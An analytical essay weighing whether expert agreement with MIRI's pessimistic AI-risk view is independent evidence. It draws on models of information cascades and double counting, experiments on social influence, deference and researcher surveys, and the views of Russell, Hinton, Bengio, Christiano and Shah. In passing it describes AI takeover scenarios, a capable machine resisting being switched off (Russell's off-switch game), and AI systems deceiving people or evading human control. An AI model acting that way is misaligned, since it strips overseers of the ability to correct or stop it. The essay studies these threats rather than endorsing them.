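In an information cascade, people see what others decided but not why, and it makes sense for each person to copy the others and ignore her own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model. The model describes people adopting or rejecting a behaviour, but it applies equally well to endorsing a claim.

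Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people decide one after another whether to endorse it. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and these pieces are conditionally independent. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

The first person has only her own evidence, so she follows it, and everyone can infer from her choice what it was. If she endorses the claim and the second person's evidence also favours it, he endorses it too. If his evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and he flips a coin. His endorsement is therefore weaker evidence than hers, since it may have come from the coin flip.

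Now suppose both have endorsed the claim. Together their endorsements make the odds 12 to 7 in favour. If the third person's evidence points against the claim, its strength is only 3 to 2, too weak to outweigh their endorsements. She therefore endorses the claim whichever way her evidence points. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her endorsement and is in the same position as she was. He and everyone after him also endorse the claim regardless of their own evidence, so their endorsements reveal nothing about that evidence.

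If the first two people disagree, the process starts over with the third. But the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

However many people join, the group settles on the right answer only about 63% of the time, barely more often than the 60% for one person alone. If all twenty people in a queue endorse the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.7. An outsider who initially gave the claim a 10% probability should raise that to 16%, whereas twenty independent endorsements would justify 99.7%.

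A respected leader makes this worse. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies her immediately. Suppose the first person is right 61% of the time and the others 60%. The second person defers to her, as does everyone after him, so they are all right 61% of the time. If the first person is right only 59% of the time, the second trusts his own evidence, and the third, who can now learn from both, is right 64% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that a first person who decides everything is often unrealistic, and that in a more general model she would instead be disproportionately influential. A founder who publishes early, and whom newcomers regard as the best informed, is in roughly the same position as this first person.

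The model doesn't fit MIRI very well, though. Its researchers publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, and when people can see one another's evidence, enough contrary evidence will change the group's mind. They also state probabilities. Someone who says 80% when her colleagues say 90% reveals a doubt that a plain endorsement would hide. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's 1991 result that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions.

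Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined since. A public discovery slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to break a cascade. MIRI's leaders have been very pessimistic since about 2020, while a great deal of new information about AI systems has come out, which is some evidence against a pure cascade. It doesn't show that their view is well founded, because people may also conform to avoid punishment or because they like to fit in, and those pressures grow as more people join.

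A cascade is most plausible for evidence that is hard to write down. A programmer might suspect from experience that trained systems are easier to control than the theory implies. If everyone senior to her seems sure that they aren't, she may attribute her suspicion to inexperience and never mention it.

### Double counting

People who discuss their reasons openly can still count the same reason several times. Suppose Ben, Alice and Carla all give a claim a probability of 10%. Ben finds an argument that he thinks should triple the odds, so he moves to 25%. He tells Alice his new estimate, and she adopts it because she trusts him. Alice passes it on to Carla without saying where she got it, and Carla moves to 25% too. When Carla tells Ben, he takes her opinion as new support, triples his odds again and reaches 50%. If his own view comes back to him twice more and he responds the same way,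 he will go to 75% and then 90%, all on the basis of one argument.

Even people more careful than Ben often don't know where an opinion started. Sam Clarke, who had worked on the 2021 survey with Carlier and Schuett, raised this worry about timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), he suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's forecast as an independent impression when the forecasts all came from the same ten or so people. One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen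 opinions were still worth little more as evidence than his alone.

Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) modelled this mistake in *Extremism and Social Learning*. Their "Credulous Bayesians" follow Bayes' rule but treat the opinions they hear as unbiased and independent. Such a person counts twenty opinions as twenty independent ones even when the effective number is two.

Suppose twenty people are estimating a quantity whose plausible values have a standard deviation of 1, and each has evidence with a typical error of 1. On their own, they would each typically be off by 0.71. They then share their evidence and treat it all as independent. Glaeser and Sunstein's formulas give these typical errors:

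| Correlation between errors in the evidence | Error they expect | Error they make | Error if they allowed for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the conversation barely improves their accuracy but leads them to think it has cut their error by more than two-thirds. At 0.8, they are less accurate than if each had judged alone. Glaeser and Sunstein also proved that adding members to a group can make it less accurate if people are credulous enough and share enough of their errors.

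### When growing confidence is rational

Groups often become more extreme after discussion, which psychologists call group polarisation. Glaeser and Sunstein show that this would happen even among perfectly rational people, provided they had separate evidence to share, so it is not necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong.

In their example, three people estimate a quantity that they initially expect to be near zero. Their private evidence suggests values of 0, 1 and 2. Each knows that a single piece of evidence is weak, so each moves only a fifth of the way towards it, giving estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. After they share their evidence, all three should estimate 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their earlier estimates, even though nobody has made a mistake.

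The same can happen with probabilities. If Ben, Alice and Carla had each found an argument that tripled the odds, and the arguments didn't overlap, each would have started the conversation at 25% and should have left it at 75%. Ben also reached 75% when he heard his own argument repeated back to him twice. An outsider who knew only that Ben had gone from 25% to 75% after talking to his friends couldn't tell which had happened.

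Even if the three pooled their evidence perfectly, the outsider should count the result only once, because Ben's 75% already includes what Alice and Carla know. If the outsider trusts their reasoning and shares their starting point, Ben's opinion alone should take her from 10% to 75%, and hearing from the other two should add nothing. A good conversation makes any one member's opinion more informative, but it reduces how much the others add.

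Glaeser and Sunstein doubted that rational pooling explains most polarisation. In a Colorado experiment they describe, groups of liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met separately to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, though most participants had heard the arguments for years and had little new to tell one another. In other experiments, people changed their views after learning only what others had concluded. Another person's conclusion can be evidence, as Goldman's critics pointed out, but it shouldn't move people much if it rests on information they already have.

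Rational pooling of evidence could explain some of the MIRI leaders' loss of hope around 2020. If several researchers had each tried a different approach to alignment and watched it fail, learning about the others' failures should have made each of them more pessimistic. Pooling would explain less if the approaches all relied on the same assumptions, or if most of the researchers had only heard about the failures from the same few colleagues.

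### Experiments on social influence

Experiments can show which effect is stronger, at least on questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and seated them in separate cubicles. They asked each group six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw nobody else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's individual answers on the last two. The researchers paid only for estimates close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

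When students saw one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the groups' collective estimates didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. At best, six of the twelve estimates would lie on each side of it, and the number on the smaller side fell by about one when students could see others' answers. Someone who relied on the range of estimates would therefore have been more likely to miss the truth after the students had influenced one another. The influence was mild, since nobody led the group or tried to persuade anyone.

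*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers recruited people online and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people linked to them. The researchers ran 13 trials with each of two kinds of 40-person network. In the decentralised kind, everyone had links to four others. In the centralised kind, one person had links to all 39 others, who had no links to each other. In eight further groups, the members had no contact with each other.

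The error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers, changed as follows:

| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, where the central person's answer pulled the average towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, where it pulled the average away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

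Error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised trials. People whose first answers were less accurate tended to revise them more, which gave the more accurate people greater influence over the final average. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person, who moved the group towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27. Accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another, so nobody could have picked a good central person in advance.

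Even in the decentralised networks, agreement grew much faster than accuracy. The spread of answers fell by 43%, while the error of the average answer fell by only 11%. An outsider who judged how much these groups had learned by how closely their members agreed would have greatly overestimated it.

Centralised influence isn't always worse. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, called centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argued that the network's effect also depends on people's first guesses. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence tended to help when a few first guesses were wildly high, and to hurt when guesses were spread more evenly. A few wild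 guesses can distort a plain average, and a central person chosen at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

That advantage disappears if the central person holds one of the extreme views. Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk is among the highest that anyone well known has published, so a group centred on him wouldn't have it. But he didn't become central by chance, and if he earned the position through good judgement, his influence could make the group more accurate. The experiments can't show whether it does, or whether less accurate people would revise their views more on a question like extinction, where nobody has ever learned that they were wrong.

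### Whom forum users say they defer to

In October 2022, Clarke invited users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to name the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. He and McCaffary published the 91 responses in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any of the others. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

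Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views they thought relied on similar assumptions. They put Yudkowsky with MIRI, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster. Those last three were among the five people named most often, so a respondent who deferred to all three might have had little more than one source.

These results are evidence against the idea that the whole community follows Yudkowsky. But they concern when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will kill everyone, and they come from forum users, not MIRI's staff. Someone could defer to Cotra on timelines and to Yudkowsky on extinction. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post reported something like the latter, saying that Yudkowsky's account of unfriendly AI had seemed sensible in 2014 and 2015, but that they had mostly deferred to him because he seemed so much smarter.

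The survey has other weaknesses. Anyone could answer it, so the respondents may not be typical even of forum users. They ranked the people they deferred to but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular names themselves defer to people in the main clusters. If so, the community has fewer independent sources than the tally suggests.

The strong result for "myself" is the hardest to interpret. Clarke and McCaffary acknowledged that respondents may have disagreed about how much checking someone must do before a view they took from others counts as their own. One commenter suggested that people with their own views had more reason to reply, because having them is "cool". Another thought that people might avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they had none, and that the survey might show whom people claim to defer to rather than whom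 they actually defer to.

### Independent impressions

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to, and how. In one of his model answers, the speaker puts her own numbers into someone else's forecasting method, thinks for half an hour and gets 2030, but adds that she hasn't checked all the method's assumptions. That answer is much more useful to a listener than "2030" alone.

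Some people go further and keep two estimates, much as Dellsén suggested for experts. They report their independent impression and make decisions using the other estimate, which accounts for what other people think. If Ben, Alice and Carla had done this, Ben would have reported 25%. Alice and Carla would have stayed at 10%, or said they had no view of their own, and Ben would not have mistaken their trust in him for new evidence.

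The word "independent" can mislead an outsider because, as a reply on Clarke's post explained, an independent impression can still draw on arguments learned from other people. Twenty researchers who had all been persuaded by reading MIRI's case could each honestly report an independent impression.

People may also find it hard to know which estimate they are reporting. Another commenter argued that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners often believe they are responding to the reasons when they are really deferring to the speaker and using the reasons as an excuse. The commenter thought that what people regard as technical evidence is nearly always disguised testimony to some degree, and warned that the two estimates tend to merge over time.

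"Nearly always" seems too strong, since people sometimes read an argument and reject it, as Shah did with the coherence argument. But even partial deference could matter a lot. Suppose each researcher in a group would put the risk at 50% on their own, but unknowingly moves two thirds of the way towards a leader's 95%. They would all report 80% as their independent impression. An outsider couldn't tell them apart from researchers who had reached 80% without the leader's influence.

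Someone judging whether a researcher's agreement is independent could learn more by asking what he thought before he knew Yudkowsky's estimate, and what new facts about AI would change his mind. If he understands the reasons for his view, he should be able to name some such facts. It would be especially informative if he could apply his reasoning to a case Yudkowsky has never discussed.

She could also ask how he treats people who disagree. One commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't produce general intelligence, people who distrust him might become more confident that it is coming soon. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a well-informed person who arrives late can break a mistaken cascade, but only if the others recognise that this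 person is well informed.

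## Scientists outside the group who became concerned

For someone who has already heard MIRI's view, agreement from a well-informed scientist who became concerned later is stronger evidence than agreement from another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, provided the scientist reached that view independently. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the obvious candidates. Most of today's AI builds on their work on neural networks, and both had spent decades on that work before they began warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, began warning about AI around ten years earlier.

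If the outsider consults only scientists who became concerned, she learns nothing from the fact that they are concerned, because she chose them for it. She would miss Yann LeCun, for example, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites him as putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. She can still learn from the concerned scientists what persuaded them and how far their views moved.

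### Warnings from before MIRI

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave no probability, and he didn't say that people would die.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to the modern argument in a 1960 essay in *Science*. Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for people to interfere, and wrote that with such a machine we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Samuel published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

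I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he meant this only if it stayed controllable. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should perhaps read "extinction".

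Turing, Good and Wiener could not have learned these ideas from Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, but he learned some of them from their work. He encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion through the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who drew on Good, so on that point Good and MIRI are closer to one source than two. Turing and Good were colleagues, so they weren't independent of each other either. Wiener's point about purposes is the most independent, since he reached it from a draughts program and old stories about wishes that go wrong.

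Later readers also chose which old remarks to remember. Many scientists in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match people but didn't raise the same alarm, and nobody collects their remarks as evidence of safety. The early warnings show that intelligent people could arrive at some of MIRI's premises on their own, but they support the weak claim at most, because a machine that takes control or pursues the wrong purpose doesn't necessarily kill everyone.

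### Stuart Russell

Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he was giving public talks about the danger by 2013, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. This doesn't make his concern independent of MIRI's, because he had already read the group's case and thought it worth presenting to students. The textbook's third edition, from 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's work on "friendly" AI. Russell later endorsed Bostrom's book.

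Russell's later work on the problem was largely his own. He traces it to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice that thing completely, and it will resist being switched off because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He proposes instead a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want and has to learn it from them.

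A model by Russell and his colleagues, the off-switch game, shows why this could help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +50 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −50. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the switch to the owner, he will stop it only in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.6 × 50 = 30. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action to the owner,

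E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so a robot that is unsure of U never loses, on average, by letting the owner decide. The result assumes that the owner knows what is good for him. It also fades as the robot becomes certain, because the two sides are then equal and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Ryan Carey showed in a 2017 MIRI paper that the incentive can disappear if programmers make mistakes in how the robot learns.

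Goldman thought this sort of engagement could make a second opinion count. Russell took the reasons seriously, found a possible answer to them, and remained worried. Although he rarely gives a probability of his own, his view of present methods is closer to MIRI's than that suggests, because he thinks the standard model will lead people to lose control of capable machines. But loss of control is a weaker claim than near-certain extinction, and he thinks researchers can find a better method.

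### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton knew of the argument for years before he acted on it. A 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom described a meeting in London that both men attended, where Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

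Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind after comparing brains with computers, which he was unusually well qualified to do. He had long assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains. By early 2023 he suspected that they already had a better way of learning than brains do. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data and then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their connections, which is much faster than people sharing what they know in words.

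That reasoning does not come from MIRI, but it mainly concerns how soon machines will overtake people. To explain why they would then be dangerous, Hinton usually says that a system able to choose its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal. MIRI's texts contain the same argument. Hinton may have worked it out for himself, but he had spent at least eight years around people who made it.

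In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10% to 20%. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. At a constant rate, 10% per decade comes to 27% over thirty years, somewhat higher than his earlier estimate, though he would probably object to taking the figure that literally.

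Hinton said in 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%, but usually gave 10% to 20% because other people he knew thought it was lower. The higher figure is his independent impression, and the lower one already includes other people's opinions. An outsider who averages Hinton's 10% to 20% with LeCun's near-zero may therefore be counting LeCun's optimism twice. She should use the higher figure, which makes Hinton much more worried than his published numbers imply, though still well short of near-certain. In August 2025 he suggested that developers might keep superintelligent AI safe by giving it something like a mother's instinct towards her child, so he probably doesn't think the case is hopeless.

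### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He has said that he already knew the arguments, partly through his students, but had looked away because he wanted to feel good about his work. He has also said that he thought about his young grandson's future. In his TED talk, as quoted by International Business Times, he said that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now take a few years.

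Like Hinton, he heard the case early and accepted it late, after a new system made him revise his view of the timing. His years of resistance suggest that he hadn't deferred to anyone. But the argument he finally accepted was the one already in circulation, and what his students had told him probably came largely from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He combined an even chance of human-level AI within about a decade with guesses about whether someone would turn it against humanity and whether defences would hold. His estimate implies a chance of roughly 40% if human-level AI arrives in that time. That is frightening, but it is less than half of what the strong claim requires, and a catastrophe need not be extinction.

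He has recently avoided giving a single figure for the risk. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In March 2026, International Business Times reports, he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to "evade human control" were on the horizon and that deploying them was not acceptable. Like Russell, he thinks the present approach to AI is dangerous and is working on a different one. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

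### How separate the three routes are

Hinton and Bengio have worked together for decades and reacted to the same new systems within months of each other. In 2024 they and Russell co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with other researchers. All three had encountered versions of MIRI's case before they became publicly concerned, so the outsider shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.5 independent opinions by the formula for the effective number. But they still add more evidence than most of MIRI's colleagues could, because they had other careers and didn't need MIRI's approval, and Hinton and Bengio had a strong motive to think well of the technology.

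The three scientists' public statements don't show which claim they hold. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which all three signed in 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In October 2025 they also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Somebody could sign both whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%.

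The probability estimates these scientists give are more informative, and they are weak evidence against the strong claim. Suppose the outsider thinks that a scientist like Hinton, having studied the question, would stop short of near-certainty with probability 0.5 if the strong claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.56, so if Yudkowsky's endorsement had raised her credence in the strong claim to 25%, Hinton's opinion should lower it to about 16%. The same opinion should raise her credence in the weak claim, but a supporter of MIRI who cites Hinton for the strong claim is citing evidence against it.

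Alarm has also grown within the AI companies, but it is less separate from the MIRI group. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has been arguing with Yudkowsky for many years. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that risk estimates in the interviews range from at least 10% to about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented.

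### What AI researchers say when AI Impacts asks them

A survey that invites a whole field avoids choosing people by their conclusions. AI Impacts has run four such surveys, which are listed in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, which took place in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

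The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as severely and permanently. AI Impacts also assigned two variants at random, one about extinction through failure to control AI and one about extinction within 100 years.

| Survey | Respondents | Median probability | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
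| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Opinion probably moved much less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a few of them switch. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so. The mean rose only slightly, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024.

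The researchers also disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile of their estimates was 1% and the 75th was 25%. Across the three variants, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At most about 14% could have been near-certain (90% or above), because a larger share would push the mean above 18.2% even if everyone else had given the lowest answer these figures allow. The true share is probably far smaller.

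A low answer doesn't strictly rule out the strong claim, which applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. But a respondent who put the chance of extinction at 10% overall, and at 90% if superintelligence were built that way, would have to think there was only one chance in nine that it would be. It's hard to believe that most respondents think so, though some may, since the same researchers didn't expect an even chance of machines automating every occupation until 2098.

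### The framing objection

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that some questions required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk and doubted that respondents had done one. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it, because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

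Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk real. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she concedes that the answers are unreliable as forecasts, but she thinks they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. She says that four versions of the question, including the one about "extremely bad" outcomes, had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

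Dietterich is right that the question on "extremely bad" outcomes asked people to suppose such machines would exist, but the three extinction questions contain no such instruction. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. In 2022 the median was 10% for extinction through loss of control and 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first. This may be partly because different people answered the two questions and the median again fell near the gap between 5% and 10%, but neither figure is reliable enough to treat as a measurement. Grace also mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. She doubts that the effect is widespread, because respondents who have thought a lot about AI's impact give similar or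 slightly higher numbers.

Worried people may also be more likely to answer, which can change the results a great deal. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before hearing the speakers, three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. AI Impacts tries to prevent this bias by leaving risk out of its invitation and paying people to respond. In 2022 it tried various logos, including MIRI's, and saw no clear difference in response rates. The best evidence against such a bias is that the median was also 5% among the 2023 respondents who had given little or very little thought to the impact of smarter-than-human machines.

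These people's opinions are valuable as independent evidence because they are very unlikely to have absorbed MIRI's case. But they have also barely considered the question, and since they are mostly guessing, their median of 5% supports the weak claim only a little.

### Surveys that ask for worries and beliefs

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, without suggesting any answers. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were the most common answers, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

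O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. The figure is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because someone who puts extinction at 10% could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But someone who was nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and expected it fairly soon, would probably not name misinformation as their greatest worry. If the outsider adds everyone who named existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment, she gets at most 12%. This survey, with a different sample and a different question, therefore also suggests that few respondents hold the strong claim.

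Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some idea of how many researchers know MIRI's concepts. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Few of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship he took part in. Only 8% of respondents knew coherent extrapolated volition well or fairly well. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation.

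Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Since 63% didn't know the concept, at least 14% must have accepted one of MIRI's main premises without knowing the literature behind it. They may not have thought of it themselves, because Field stated the idea in the questionnaire and asked only whether they agreed.

Accepting a premise is also far from accepting the conclusion. In the same survey, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said that people generally overstate those risks. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, so most of the disagreement must have other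 causes.

All these surveys predate the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but very small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October. Of those who answered, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Concern may well have spread since AI Impacts last asked, but a "major risk" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%, so the poll can't show whether more researchers now accept the strong claim.

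## Researchers who know the arguments and put the risk lower

Most of the researchers in these surveys had never studied MIRI's case, so their doubts don't show how well it withstands scrutiny. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have known the case for years and have debated it with Yudkowsky at length, but none of them is nearly as certain as he is. Researchers can evidently read the same texts and talk to the same people without accepting the strong claim. These dissenters can also tell an outsider exactly which premises they reject.

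### Paul Christiano

Christiano's estimates answer several different questions. In a 2019 interview, which Shah summarised in his newsletter in January 2020, he said that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. In 2023 he published a longer list, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives the breakdown:

| Outcome | Probability | Of which |
|---|---|---|
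| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by later AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, the rest from other causes |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. He warned that the figures were rough guesses that changed from day to day. They also imply that most people would have about an even chance of surviving a takeover, which he attributes partly to the possibility that the AI might care about humans a little. So even if he became certain of a takeover, he would still be far from the strong claim.

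His main disagreement with MIRI is about an earlier step. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that researchers have to align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. He thought people could succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they would get neither.

Christiano replied that June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began with 19 points of agreement, including that AI might seize power abruptly and that people would have very little chance of controlling an extremely powerful unaligned system. He also agreed that there would be a critical try, but he thought researchers could learn useful things before it, for example by studying how AI systems deceive people while the systems are still bad at it. He expected AI to improve gradually, so it would speed up alignment research before it could overpower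 anyone.

MIRI expects such trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work, according to Shah's newsletter. A method could pass every test on weak systems and still fail on the first strong one. Christiano doesn't rule that out, but he objects that Yudkowsky's arguments support serious worry rather than the near certainty Yudkowsky asserts.

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky contains more than twenty objections, but they amount to fewer independent reasons for doubt. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), which mostly criticises Christiano, traces them to three underlying views. The first is that progress will be gradual, the second is that researchers can align AI of roughly the present kind, and the third is about what sort of argument should count.

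### Rohin Shah

Shah estimated in the same newsletter about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He expected warning signs, and he thought machine-learning researchers would respond to them by fixing the underlying problem, since nobody wants an AI with the wrong goals. He also thought the classic arguments for AI risk had gaps.

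Shah's estimate depended heavily on how suddenly AI would become powerful. If it happened in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was very unsure of that figure. His overall estimate was only 10%, so he must have given a sudden jump a probability of at most one in seven (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1). Someone who was sure of a sudden jump but otherwise agreed with Shah would put the risk at 70%, much closer to MIRI.

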